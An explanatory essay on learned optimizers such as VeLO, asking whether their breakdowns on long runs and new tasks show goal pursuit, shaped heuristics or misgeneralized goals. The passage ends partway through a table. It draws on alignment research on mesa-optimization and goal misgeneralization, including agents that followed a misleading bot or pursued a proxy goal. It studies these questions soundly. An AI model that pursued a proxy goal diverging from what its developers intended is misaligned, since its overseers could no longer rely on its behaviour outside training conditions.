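# Failures of learned optimizers outside their training conditions as evidence about goal pursuit

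## How learned optimizers work and how they are trained

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that trains other neural networks, replacing the hand-written formula normally used, such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam. At each training step, it takes in gradients and other statistics and outputs a change to each parameter of the network being trained, called the optimizee. An earlier training process sets the learned optimizer's own parameters by running it on many small problems and adjusting them so that the optimizees reach a lower loss (a measure of their error).

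Learned optimizers can be several times faster than Adam on problems similar to those they were trained on. On less similar problems they often fail, with the loss stalling or shooting up when runs last longer, when models are much larger, or when the task is reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. These failures bear on a familiar question in alignment theory. A process that selects a system for achieving some result may produce a system that aims at the result, or a collection of rules that happened to achieve it during selection. Good performance under the original conditions is compatible with either. Learned optimizers are convenient for studying this question because they are small, their selection criterion is an explicit formula, and engineers have documented their failures in detail. But those engineers were studying speed and stability and did not ask whether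 an optimizer has a goal, so any conclusion about goal pursuit is an inference from their results.

### From a formula to a network

Write φ for the parameters of the optimizee and g for the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. SGD moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

φ(t+1) = φ(t) − α × g(t)

Here t counts training steps and α is the learning rate, a single number that people choose. Adam is more complex, but it is still a fixed formula with a few adjustable numbers. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get its step.

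Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, present the learned optimizer as a substitution in this equation. Call the change that SGD makes U(g; α) = α × g. Then let U be a neural network with many parameters of its own, θ:

φ(t+1) = φ(t) − U(g(t), other features; θ)

The other features can include the current parameter values, running averages of past gradients, the loss, or the step number. Most designs run the same small network separately on every parameter of the optimizee, so a network with a couple of hundred weights can update a model with millions of parameters. It can therefore be applied to models far larger than those it was trained on, though it may not work on them.

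The optimizee's parameters, φ, change at every step, while the optimizer's parameters, θ, stay fixed during use, even if the optimizer does badly on a new problem. Within the optimizer, only the running averages and, in some designs, a short-term memory change in response to the problem.

### Two loops and a score

Finding a good θ takes two nested loops. The inner loop, called inner training, is one ordinary training run. It starts with a fresh optimizee, applies U for N steps, and records the loss ℓ(t) at each step. N is called the run's horizon. The outer loop, called meta-training, adjusts θ slightly based on the run's results and then starts another run, usually on a different problem. It repeats this over very many runs.

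The score that meta-training lowers is the meta-loss, L(θ). It usually takes one of two forms:

average loss: L(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(N)]

final loss: L(θ) = ℓ(N)

Average loss and final loss can rank optimizers differently. Suppose one optimizer produces losses of 2, 1, 1 and 1 over a four-step run, and another produces 4, 4, 3 and 0.5. The first has the lower average (1.25 against about 2.9), but the second has the lower final loss. A rule selected on final loss may therefore let the loss plateau or even rise for part of a run, and Metz and colleagues report that theirs sometimes does. So a mid-run rise in loss is weak evidence of anything unless we know which meta-loss was used to train the rule.

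*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) introduced the modern form of this set-up, although attempts to learn update rules go back to around 1990. Its optimizer was an LSTM, a neural network with a memory that carries over from step to step, and most runs lasted 100 steps. The researchers cared about the final loss but trained the optimizer on the sum of losses over the whole run, because when training uses short pieces of a run, a score based only on the last step gives no training signal for the steps before it. A learned optimizer can therefore be trained on a different criterion from the one its builders care about because that criterion is more convenient.

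Andrychowicz and colleagues adjusted θ by backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a neural network. Over thousands of inner steps, gradients computed this way become very noisy, so later groups mostly turned to evolution strategies. These methods make many slightly perturbed copies of θ, run inner training with each copy, and measure the resulting meta-loss. The average of the perturbations, each weighted by its meta-loss, estimates the gradient of the meta-loss, and θ then moves against that gradient.

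Evolution strategies use only the scores, not any information about how U arrives at its changes. If two rules worked quite differently but their scores were the same and responded in the same way to small perturbations, evolution strategies would have no basis for preferring either.

### One update, step by step

*Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) presents a very small optimizer, with 197 parameters, that many later designs copy. The example below follows a single weight in an optimizee through one step.

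The optimizer first updates its running averages, which include three of the weight's gradient that decay at different rates and one of the squared gradient. It also averages squared gradients over the rows and columns of the matrix that contains the weight, a memory-saving technique from the hand-designed optimizer Adafactor. It then computes 39 input features, including the weight's current value, the averages themselves, eleven numbers that encode how many steps have passed, and ratios such as the averaged gradient divided by the square root of the averaged squared gradient, which is close to Adam's step.

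Next it rescales every feature except the step-count ones, so that the feature's mean square across the whole matrix is 1. The 39 numbers then pass through two layers of four units each, and two numbers come out, a direction d and a magnitude m. The optimizer combines them as follows:

change = λ₁ × d × exp(λ₂ × m)

new value = old value − change

Both constants, λ₁ and λ₂, are 0.001. The exponential is always positive, so the sign of d determines the direction in which the weight moves, and m scales the step. With d = 1 and m = 0, the weight moves by 0.001. Doubling that step through m alone would require an m of about 693. The small constants prevent wild steps early in meta-training. Implementations vary slightly. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, set both constants to 0.01 and add the change instead of subtracting it, which the network can compensate for by flipping the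 sign of d. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, still use this recipe as one of their two base designs, while noting that hand-designed optimizers remain the dominant choice in practice.

The 39 features include neither the loss nor a forecast of the loss after the step. The gradient carries local information about the loss, and anything else that makes this rule tend to reduce the loss was encoded in its 197 parameters during meta-training. Adam doesn't use the loss or a forecast of it either, but people designed its update rule to reduce the loss.

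### VeLO

VeLO ("versatile learned optimizer") is the main historical case because Metz, Harrison and their colleagues at Google meta-trained it at far greater scale than anyone had before, and published its failures as well as its successes. It is also a more interesting candidate for goal pursuit than the 197-parameter rule because it receives more information about how training is going and can respond in more ways.

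VeLO's lower level is a tiny network much like the one above, with four hidden units, which runs on every parameter. Its upper level is an LSTM with 512 hidden units, and one copy runs for each tensor of the optimizee (a block of parameters such as one layer's weight matrix). At each step, the LSTM outputs a step-size factor and a set of mixing weights, which blend a stored bank of tiny networks into the one that updates that tensor. VeLO can therefore, in effect, change its per-parameter rule during a run. The LSTM copies also share a signal, so what happens in one layer can affect the steps in another. The size of each step scales with the overall magnitude of the tensor's values.

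The LSTM's inputs include the fraction of training completed and the training loss. The user has to state the total number of steps at the start, and VeLO receives a set of values that switch from about −1 to about +1 as the run passes fixed marks, from 3% of the way through to just past the end. This lets meta-training produce schedules, such as smaller steps near the end. VeLO also keeps running averages of the loss over ten timescales and compares them, giving values near −1 when the loss is falling, 0 when it is not changing, and +1 when it is rising. Metz and colleagues included these features so that the optimizer could detect divergence, in which the loss grows out of control. The comparison deliberately removes the scale of the loss, so the LSTM receives information about whether the loss is falling but not how low it is.

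The team randomly generated meta-training tasks that involved training image classifiers, image generators, language models or other learned optimizers. The tasks varied in network width, depth, dataset and activation function, and some also had rescaled weights, delayed gradients or lower numerical precision. Nearly all were small because each had to run many times. The simplest image classifiers had at most four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units. Every run began from randomly initialized parameters, and the meta-loss was the final training loss.

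Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning) over roughly four weeks, using slightly more than 4,000 chips at the peak. The team monitored results on separate evaluation tasks and intervened when they were unhappy with them. They added larger problems when VeLO began to overfit to the small ones, and went back to an earlier version when it started to diverge. In the last phase, they increased the length of the longest runs from 20,000 steps to 200,000 because VeLO was doing badly on long runs. They describe the procedure as fairly ad hoc and hard to replicate.

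It is fair to say that meta-training selected VeLO for low final loss on many small tasks, but the process as a whole did not minimize any single quantity. Losses on different tasks have different scales, so tasks with large losses would have dominated a simple average of the meta-gradients. Metz and colleagues therefore rescaled each task's meta-gradient to the same length before averaging. They acknowledge that this gives up a well-defined overall meta-loss, and that the resulting step can sometimes point in a direction that does not lower loss at all.

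On a benchmark of 83 small tasks within its range, VeLO, with no tuning, trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times faster on about half of them.

### Distribution shift and meta-generalization

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a learned optimizer is meta-trained and those in which it is used. Tasks outside the meta-training conditions are out of distribution. The shift can be in the kind of optimizee, its size, the horizon, the initial parameter values, or how the gradients arise. A single application can change several of these at once, which makes it harder to isolate the cause of a failure.

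Meta-generalization is how well a learned optimizer works on tasks unlike those of its meta-training. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, use the term for longer horizons as well as new tasks. In machine learning, generalization usually means performance on new data. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) distinguishes the two as meta-level and base-level generalization. An image classifier that handles new photographs well shows base-level generalization, but this is little evidence of whether the optimizer that trained it could also train a language model.

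More meta-training can make a learned optimizer worse on tasks it was not trained on. Metz and colleagues meta-trained the 197-parameter optimizer on one task, a simple network classifying small pictures of clothing, and kept testing it on another, a convolutional network classifying photographs of objects and animals. At first it improved on both tasks and beat the hand-designed optimizers on both. Later it kept improving on the first task but got worse on the second. By then, meta-training was selecting for low loss on pictures of clothing specifically. The same thing can happen to an optimizer that contains no neural network. When the team tuned the settings of a variant of Adam on the clothing task, further tuning eventually hurt performance on some of the other tasks.

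Some failure outside the training conditions is probably unavoidable. Andrychowicz and colleagues point to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that for combinatorial problems, no algorithm beats random search on average over all possible problems. An optimizer can therefore do better on one class of problems only by specializing in it. This limit would also apply to an optimizer whose only goal was low loss, so failure alone can't show whether a learned optimizer has that goal, though the way it fails might. VeLO falls behind on very long runs, on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on reinforcement learning. Some newer designs hold up much better, including Celo2 and the optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), which was meta-trained on 160-step runs and then used for 100,000-step runs.

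Selection for low loss, imperfect as it was, produced VeLO's update rule. Does the rule itself aim at low loss?

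## Rival explanations of a breakdown and what would tell them apart

Meta-training selected VeLO's update rule for low loss, but many things do what they were selected to do without aiming at it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what some process optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, and a designer chose its shape for that, but the cap has no goal. Plants, on this account, also carry out heuristics that evolution selected and aren't trying to achieve anything.

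The purpose of every learned optimizer is to achieve low meta-loss. The word "optimizer" describes this purpose and doesn't show that low loss is also the system's goal, just as a bottle cap has a purpose without having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues set this kind of system aside because they were interested in trained models that come to perform optimization as a means to some other task, whereas a learned optimizer's task is optimization from the start. Using their distinction here extends it beyond the cases they had in mind.

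### Three hypotheses

Suppose a learned optimizer works well on short runs, but its loss rises sharply on a much longer one. The optimizer may be a shaped heuristic, a rule that exists because it lowered loss in meta-training but does not itself aim at low loss. Such a rule would encode regularities like "early in a run, when gradients are about this large, steps about that large work well", and would fail where those regularities stopped holding.

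The breakdown may instead come from limited pursuit. The optimizer would then be aiming at low loss but have too little information, memory or skill to reach it in every setting, just as a beginner can try to win a chess game and still lose to a grandmaster.

The optimizer may also be competently pursuing a related goal, one that coincided with low loss during meta-training but diverges from it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors, head for the red objects, or fail to generalize at all. For VeLO, an obvious candidate for such a goal is low loss at the announced last step, because its meta-loss was the final training loss and it receives the planned length of the run as an input. An optimizer with that goal would have no reason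 to keep the loss low after the announced end. If a user announced 10,000 steps and then continued to 20,000, the loss could be very low at step 10,000 and very high later without any lapse in competence.

These hypotheses can be combined. An optimizer could adjust its step sizes in response to the loss, which looks like goal pursuit, while following a fixed schedule in everything else.

### The argument from failure

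The argument that breakdowns reveal a mere heuristic goes roughly like this:

1. In the conditions of its meta-training, the optimizer reliably lowers the loss.
2. In some other conditions, it stops lowering the loss or drives it up.
3. A system that aimed at low loss would lower it in those other conditions too.
4. So the optimizer does not aim at low loss.
5. A rule that lowers loss where meta-training selected it to, without aiming at low loss, is a shaped heuristic.
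6. So the optimizer is a shaped heuristic.

Engineers have documented the first two premises well. The third is false as it stands, because a system can pursue a goal and fail to achieve it. *Teleology* (Tugby 2024), a survey of philosophical work on goals and functions, gives the example of a homing missile that has the goal of destroying its target but misses because the target releases decoys.

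A learned optimizer could aim at low loss and still fail for many reasons. It may receive little or no information about the loss, and because its parameters stay fixed, it can't learn from one failed run how to handle the next. It might also be unable to tell that a model a thousand times larger than any in its meta-training needs smaller steps.

The fifth premise also has a gap. If an optimizer does not aim at low loss, it does not follow that it has no goal, because it could be aiming at the nearby goal.

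A more careful third premise would be that a system that aimed at low loss, *and was able to lower it in those conditions*, would do so. This is much more plausible, but the argument now needs evidence that the optimizer had that ability. Without that evidence, the optimizer may have aimed at low loss but been unable to lower it in those conditions.

The hypothesis that a learned optimizer pursues a goal with limited competence rules nothing out if every failure can be put down to incompetence. The same defense would let us claim that a leaking bottle cap pursues the goal of keeping water in the bottle. To be worth considering, the hypothesis has to specify which abilities the optimizer lacks and what it should still manage with the abilities it has. An optimizer that receives no loss can't be expected to react to it, but a failure to react is harder to blame on incompetence when the optimizer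 receives a clear signal of rising loss and is able to take smaller steps.

### When a failure shows a wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that a trained model has misgeneralized its goal if, in a new setting, it has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behavior fits some other goal instead. If it lacks those capabilities, they call the breakdown a capability failure. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch.

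Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, it often had an expert bot to follow. The researchers then paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and was penalized repeatedly, although its past rewards were among its inputs. It still steered skilfully around obstacles. They classify this failure as a misgeneralized goal. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they classify as a capability failure.

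Many breakdowns of learned optimizers look more like the upside-down case. To call a failure goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues require some non-trivial task that the model still does nearly as well as possible, and when the loss explodes, it is not obvious that there is one. There would be such a task if the loss were excellent at the step the optimizer was told would be its last, and poor only afterwards.

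Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of long runs. An agent in a grid world gained reward by collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. One version of the agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. Over 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made further shields useless, but the agent trained on 25-step episodes still collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes almost eliminated the difference. Two goals that lead to the same behavior in training can therefore lead to different behavior just because the system runs for longer, and this might also happen when a learned optimizer runs past its meta-training horizon.

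The definition helps less in separating goal pursuit from heuristics. Shah and colleagues do not require a model to represent a goal internally or to want anything, so a shaped heuristic would count as having a nearby goal if its outputs happened to fit that goal. Their test of capability is also hard to apply. If an optimizer recovers after brief tuning on long runs, the tuning may have uncovered an existing ability or supplied a new one.

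People who study trained models in general have the same difficulty. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judges the known examples of goal misgeneralization to be sparse and open to interpretation. Hadshar also discusses falsehoods from language models, which could come from a badly specified training objective or from a lack of ability, and concludes that choosing between these descriptions is a matter of judgment.

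### How far a failure should move the odds

Bayes' rule shows why a breakdown alone settles so little. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if heuristic ÷ probability of the evidence if limited pursuit)

This example uses illustrative numbers and leaves out the nearby goal. Suppose a shaped heuristic and a limited pursuer are equally likely at first, and that on runs far longer than the meta-training horizon, the heuristic would fail with probability 0.9 and the pursuer with probability 0.8. If we then observe a failure, the odds in favor of the heuristic become 1 × 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so its probability rises from 50% to 1.125/2.125, or about 53%.

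The details of how the optimizer fails can matter far more than the fact that it fails. Suppose it keeps taking large steps while its inputs show a steep rise in loss, and that this behavior is four times as likely under the heuristic as under limited pursuit. If the behavior is independent of the failure given each hypothesis, the odds in favor of the heuristic become 1.125 × 4 = 4.5, and its probability rises to about 82%. If the behavior were instead four times as likely under limited pursuit, the heuristic's probability would fall to about 22%.

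Ten failures like the original one would raise the probability to about 76%, but only if they were independent. Ten failures on large models might all happen because the steps are too big, in which case the last nine add little evidence.

On the same numbers, an unexpected success would be stronger evidence than an expected failure. The heuristic succeeds on the long run with probability 0.1 and the limited pursuer with probability 0.2, so a success would halve the heuristic's odds and lower its probability to 33%. But designers can build robustness into a rule, for instance by rescaling its inputs, which makes success likely even for a heuristic. So the success of the optimizer that went from 160-step meta-training to 100,000-step use doesn't mean that it probably has a goal.

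The nearby-goal hypothesis needs its own probabilities. General failure is no more likely under it than under the other hypotheses, but a loss that is low at the announced end and gets worse afterwards would be much more likely.

### Persistence, plasticity and the intentional stance

In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers of biology studied what sort of behavior is more likely from a system with a goal. Homing missiles and thermostats had made it seem possible to define goals without mentioning minds. Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed two criteria, plasticity and persistence. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* reports Nagel's definitions. Behavior is plastic with respect to some state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to disturbances that would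 otherwise keep it from the state. One standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys adjust how much water they remove and the muscles adjust how much they release.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measured persistence and plasticity in bacteria following a chemical gradient and in a person following a heat gradient. They define persistence as how much more likely than chance the system is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by comparing how much the path lengthens as the starting point gets farther away with how much a direct route would lengthen. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and give no cut-off above which a system has a goal. Researchers could test learned optimizers in a similar way by disturbing the optimizee's parameters during a run and comparing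 how often the loss then falls with how often it would fall after random steps.

The best-known objection is that a marble in a bowl passes. It rolls to the bottom from any starting point, and does so again if someone pushes it. The objection is especially awkward here because SGD on a simple loss is very nearly a marble in a bowl. Take a single parameter φ and the loss ½cφ², where c is the steepness of the bowl. The gradient is cφ, so each step gives

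φ(t+1) = (1 − αc) × φ(t)

With a learning rate α of 0.1 and curvature c = 5, SGD halves the distance to the minimum at every step, from any start and after any disturbance. With c = 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so every step overshoots and the distance grows by half. The same fixed formula looks persistent and plastic in the range where it converges, and outside that range the loss grows without bound. It would be odd to explain this divergence by saying that SGD had a goal of low loss at the lower curvature and lost it at the higher one.

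Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, replies that the marble isn't really persistent. If someone puts barriers inside the bowl, the marble gets stuck behind them, while a hungry rat in a maze with a blocked passage finds another way to the food. Using alternative routes is therefore a better sign of a goal than returning to the same place. Others accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very slight degree. Bedau objects that, on this view, a defective system would count as aiming at whatever wrong state it keeps returning to. A learned optimizer that always stalls at a mediocre loss would then have that loss as its goal.

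For Tugby, though, the most serious problem is goal failure. Persistence and plasticity define a goal by the state a system tends to reach, so they help little when the system doesn't reach one, as in any breakdown. Worse, unsuccessful behavior usually fits several goals. If a baby cries at night and nobody wakes up, the crying alone does not determine whether the baby wanted milk or a cuddle.

A common test for a goal is to ask what the system would do in slightly different circumstances. By this test, a dog pawing at the door of a cave has the goal of getting out if it would leave when the door opened. But the dog might feel the cold outside and decide to stay, so the test can be wrong when the intervention changes the goal. Learned optimizers are easier to test than dogs because an engineer can save a run at any point and restart it repeatedly with the same parameters, changing one input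 each time.

Such interventions can also separate a goal from things that merely accompany it. Kodaj discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's objection that if some event always occurs alongside the goal, behavior directed at the goal will look equally directed at the event. In response, Kodaj proposes engineering a situation in which only one of them occurs. Giving VeLO a false run length would do this by separating low loss at the announced last step from low loss at the actual last step.

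A different approach is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and seeing whether this helps explain and predict its behavior. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Dennett sees no sharp line between having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them, so the only question is whether the description is useful. An engineer might predict that VeLO will take smaller steps near the end of a run because it "wants" a low final loss and "believes" little time is left. Shah and colleagues drew on the intentional stance for their account of goals.

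Describing an optimizer as having beliefs and desires can be useful even when a simpler description would predict its behavior equally well. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which take long detours to reach prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to plan the route in advance. Experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb based on horizontal lines in their field of vision. Explaining the detours by beliefs and desires would make the behavior harder to understand. Similarly, a plain curve of step size against time might predict VeLO's smaller steps just as well as attributing beliefs and desires to it. The intentional stance is justified only if it predicts something that the simpler description misses, preferably in conditions that meta-training did not cover.

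### Five diagnostic questions

The ideas above suggest five questions to ask about any breakdown. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by whether it searches internally among options, so they would not accept answers based on behavior as final. But those answers can still be more probable under one hypothesis than another.

| Question | Expected of a shaped heuristic | Expected of limited pursuit |
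|---|---|---|
| Does the rule correct course when the loss it receives rises? | Mainly for rises like those in meta-training | For unfamiliar rises as well |
| Does it preserve a low loss already reached? | Only if meta-training rewarded this | Yes, if its inputs reveal that the loss is getting worse |
| Does it try other means when the usual one fails? | It repeats its usual response | It changes its response, if its design allows |
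| Does its behavior follow a cue such as a clock even when the loss contradicts it? | Often | Less often, because the loss should sometimes outweigh the cue |
| Does restoring the scale of inputs or outputs restore performance? | Often | Often |

The simplest form of persistence is correcting course when the loss rises. This is a fair test of VeLO, which receives the loss, but only an indirect test of optimizers that don't. If an optimizer does correct course, that is weak evidence for a goal, because meta-training could easily produce a reflex of the form "if the loss rises, take smaller steps". Successfully correcting a kind of rise that never occurred in meta-training would be stronger evidence. If an optimizer doesn't correct course, that counts against goal pursuit only if smaller or different steps would have helped.

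Preserving a low loss takes less skill than reaching one, because an optimizer can nearly always do it by changing the model very little. The design with 197 parameters can output a direction close to zero. If an optimizer ruins a well-trained model anyway, the difficulty of the task is a weak explanation. Missing information is a better one, since VeLO's inputs don't show how low the loss is at the start, though they should reflect the damage once it begins. Raising the loss temporarily may also lead to a lower loss later. The test therefore has to include the final loss of the run, particularly for an optimizer whose goal might be low loss at the end.

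The question about other means comes from the rat and the marble. An optimizer's usual means might be to follow the averaged gradient at a certain step size. It could instead take much smaller steps, leave one layer unchanged or, in VeLO's case, blend its stored networks differently. No two updates are numerically identical, so we risk counting every one as a different means. Kodaj deals with a similar worry by insisting that we describe the routes and the outcome at the same level of detail. If the outcome of interest is whether the loss explodes, a step of 0.0011 instead of 0.001 is hardly a different means. Some optimizers also have very few alternatives, so their repetition would be better evidence about their design than about their goals.

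The clock question is whether a cue has taken the place of the goal. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down through the water each day in response to light, although the benefit probably comes from something that varies with light, such as the danger from predators. An experimenter can separate the two with a lamp. With VeLO, the experimenter would keep the recorded losses and gradients fixed and change the run length it is given. If the steps grow or shrink with the clock when the opposite change would better reduce the loss, the rule is following the clock.

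In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reason for caution about that result. They argue that goal-directed activities in living things start and stop in response to markers, never to the goal itself. Platelets, for example, cannot detect an injury itself. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, and this is normally reliable. Mistakes occur because different things can carry similar markers, so following a misleading cue is compatible with having a goal. The clock could be such a marker, and an optimizer that aims at low loss on the announced last step needs it. A stronger sign of a heuristic would be that the loss record *never* outweighs the clock, however badly they conflict. The agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment behaved much like this when it kept following the wrong bot even though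 its inputs included the penalties.

Restoring scale mostly tests what went wrong. In the SGD example, cutting every step in the steep bowl to a fifth of its size brings the multiplier from −1.5 back to 0.5, and the loss falls again. If a similar change rescues a learned optimizer, the problem was calibration, and most of what the optimizer needed was already in place. This would count against the explanation that it was pursuing a nearby goal, because there is no obvious reason why rescaling should turn competent pursuit of something else into pursuit of low loss. The test is much less useful for distinguishing a heuristic from limited pursuit. Either would recover because its inputs or outputs were back in their familiar range, just as the agent with the upside-down view would presumably have recovered if someone had turned the picture the right way up. Any difference lies in whether the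 optimizer could have made the adjustment itself. If its inputs contained evidence that the steps were too large and its outputs allowed smaller ones, but an engineer still had to step in, a heuristic becomes somewhat more likely.

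## Tests with longer training and different starting points

VeLO sometimes raises the loss again after reaching a low value, even though it receives the training loss as an input. Metz and colleagues saw this when they continued training past the run length VeLO had been given, and saw something similar when it took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained. VeLO also did badly on very long runs, which are a simpler case because the length it had been given was correct.

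### Very long runs

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on runs of up to 100,000 steps when its meta-training runs were 20,000 steps long. It worked well on some models, but on others the loss rose and fell erratically. Extending the meta-training runs to 200,000 steps helped a great deal, as did making one update for every ten gradients. Even so, the finished VeLO starts to fall behind hand-designed optimizers as runs approach 200,000 steps, and it falls further behind on longer runs.

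The most dramatic example comes from training a graph network, a model that works on objects and the links between them, to predict the energies of crystals from their atoms and the distances between the atoms. VeLO's meta-training included neither graph networks nor scientific data. VeLO reached a lower loss in 46,000 steps than Adam, with a tuned constant learning rate, did in 184,000, and it was still far more effective than Adam on runs of up to about 150,000 steps. On runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than Adam and worse than it had on shorter runs.

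Trouble just inside the 200,000-step limit is not very surprising, because only about 4% of training runs last longer than 150,000 steps. The team drew run lengths log-uniformly, which makes a run of 200 to 2,000 steps as likely as one of 20,000 to 200,000. Huang and colleagues add that starting every run from random parameters biases meta-training toward the early steps and leaves the later ones under-trained.

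The graph network result doesn't fit the nearby goal of low loss at the announced last step, because the loss was poor at that step. Choosing between a shaped heuristic and limited pursuit is harder. An optimizer that can train this model well in 150,000 steps could do the same within a longer run and then leave the weights almost unchanged. But it would need a signal for when to stop, and VeLO's clock gives only the fraction of the run completed, so it reads the same halfway through a 20,000-step run as halfway through a 300,000-step one. The loss record would be a better signal, provided that the loss rose during the run and didn't just stay high.

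Kristiansen, Sandler and colleagues (2024) report a sharper collapse in *Narrowing the Focus*. They trained an image classifier on half the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then meta-trained a new instance of VeLO to adapt the classifier to 25 unfamiliar categories in 10 to 500 steps. They then tested VeLO on longer runs, giving it the correct length each time. On categories from a separate collection of photographs of places, the classifier's accuracy was 79% after a 250-step run, 77% after 500 steps, 56% after 1,000 and 4% after 2,500, which is about what guessing among 25 categories gives.

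On the same test, the original VeLO improved with longer runs and reached 83%. It had never trained a pretrained model before, but these run lengths were well within the range it was trained on. The new instance collapsed, although it had trained from this starting model before, but not at these run lengths.

This is some of the best evidence for a shaped heuristic. The clock was correct and the starting model was the one used in meta-training, yet the trained model's accuracy was terrible at the announced last step. An optimizer that can reach 79% in 250 steps has most of the skill it needs to be at 79% at step 2,500, because it could repeat those 250 steps and then take tiny ones. It also received the loss as an input. The photographs were new, but Kristiansen and colleagues describe a sharp decline on longer runs generally and found that changing the photographs made little difference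 to how the optimizers compared.

The new instance may have been a poor example, though, because its meta-training was tiny compared with the original's and very unstable, although it eventually converged. Kristiansen and colleagues suspect that VeLO's complexity makes it sensitive to any departure from its training conditions, especially in the number of steps. Their own optimizer, L3RS, is much more constrained, choosing only a step size for each layer and a mixture of the Adam and SGD directions. L3RS has similar clock and loss inputs and the same 500-step limit in meta-training, yet on ImageNet categories its accuracy rose from 88.5% at 500 steps to 89.4% at 2,500. An optimizer with roughly the same information can therefore avoid the collapse. This doesn't mean L3RS has a goal, since its designers limited how much damage it could do.

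### The announced run length

VeLO's clock consists of nine numbers. If t is the current step and T is the announced total, each one is

tanh(10 × (t/T − s))

where s is one of nine marks between 0.03 and 1.1.

The clock has a large effect on training. Metz and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network with announced lengths from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and in each run the loss dropped sharply just before the end. They also measured step sizes on other models and found that VeLO follows a schedule nobody programmed. The steps grow quickly at first, shrink quickly, grow slowly through much of the run, and shrink again near the end. The early growth and final decay resemble schedules people write for hand-designed optimizers, but the team had not seen the slow growth in the middle before.

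On some easy tasks VeLO appears slow because most of the improvement comes at the end of the run. Metz and colleagues explain that it has "no incentive" to reach a low loss early. They are describing the meta-loss, which scored only the end of each run, though the phrase sounds like a description of a goal. A hand-designed optimizer whose learning rate decays toward the end often produces a late drop in loss too.

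In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested how much the announced number of steps matters. They used four tasks from an MLCommons benchmark that sets a performance target and a time limit for each task. MLCommons is an industry consortium. For each task, they calculated how many steps VeLO could complete within the limit and announced either that number or 75% of it. The full lengths ranged from about 7,500 to 157,000 steps, all within VeLO's meta-training range.

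When the run length VeLO received as input was the full length, it reached the training target on only one task, training a graph network to predict properties of molecules, in 13,215 of the allowed 14,859 seconds. When the input was 75% of the full length, VeLO missed that target but reached the one for Criteo, an online advertising task, in 6,088 of 11,387 seconds. It missed the training targets on the other two tasks, which involved medical scans and photographs, with both inputs. Rezk and colleagues think the shorter input made VeLO too greedy on the molecule task, so it settled on a poor solution. They conclude that users have to tune the run length they give VeLO, although Metz and colleagues had presented it as needing no tuning.

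The differences seem larger than they are because a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. In a separate comparison on Criteo with a fixed number of steps, VeLO narrowly missed the target training loss of 0.1225, reaching 0.1229. On validation data, both settings reached the same three of the four targets.

A system aiming for a low loss by a deadline should work differently if the deadline changes, so this sensitivity doesn't count against goal pursuit.

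### Continuing a finished run

People often keep training a model after the planned run ends. Metz and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with VeLO, each treating the clock and VeLO's internal state (its running averages and the LSTM's memory) differently. In their illustrative example, VeLO trained an image classifier for 8,000 steps and then for another 12,000. They also compared the methods on 620 tasks, each with 20,000 steps in total and a break at a random point, on average halfway through.

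| Method | Internal state | Clock when the 12,000 extra steps begin | Results on the 620 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive continue | Kept | 100%, rising to 250% | Worst method in 52% of cases |
| Full reset | Cleared | 0% of 12,000 steps | Second worst overall |
| Reset steps | Kept | 0% of 12,000 steps | Best of the four in 25% of cases |
| Increase steps | Kept | 40% of 20,000 steps | Best of the four in 49% of cases |

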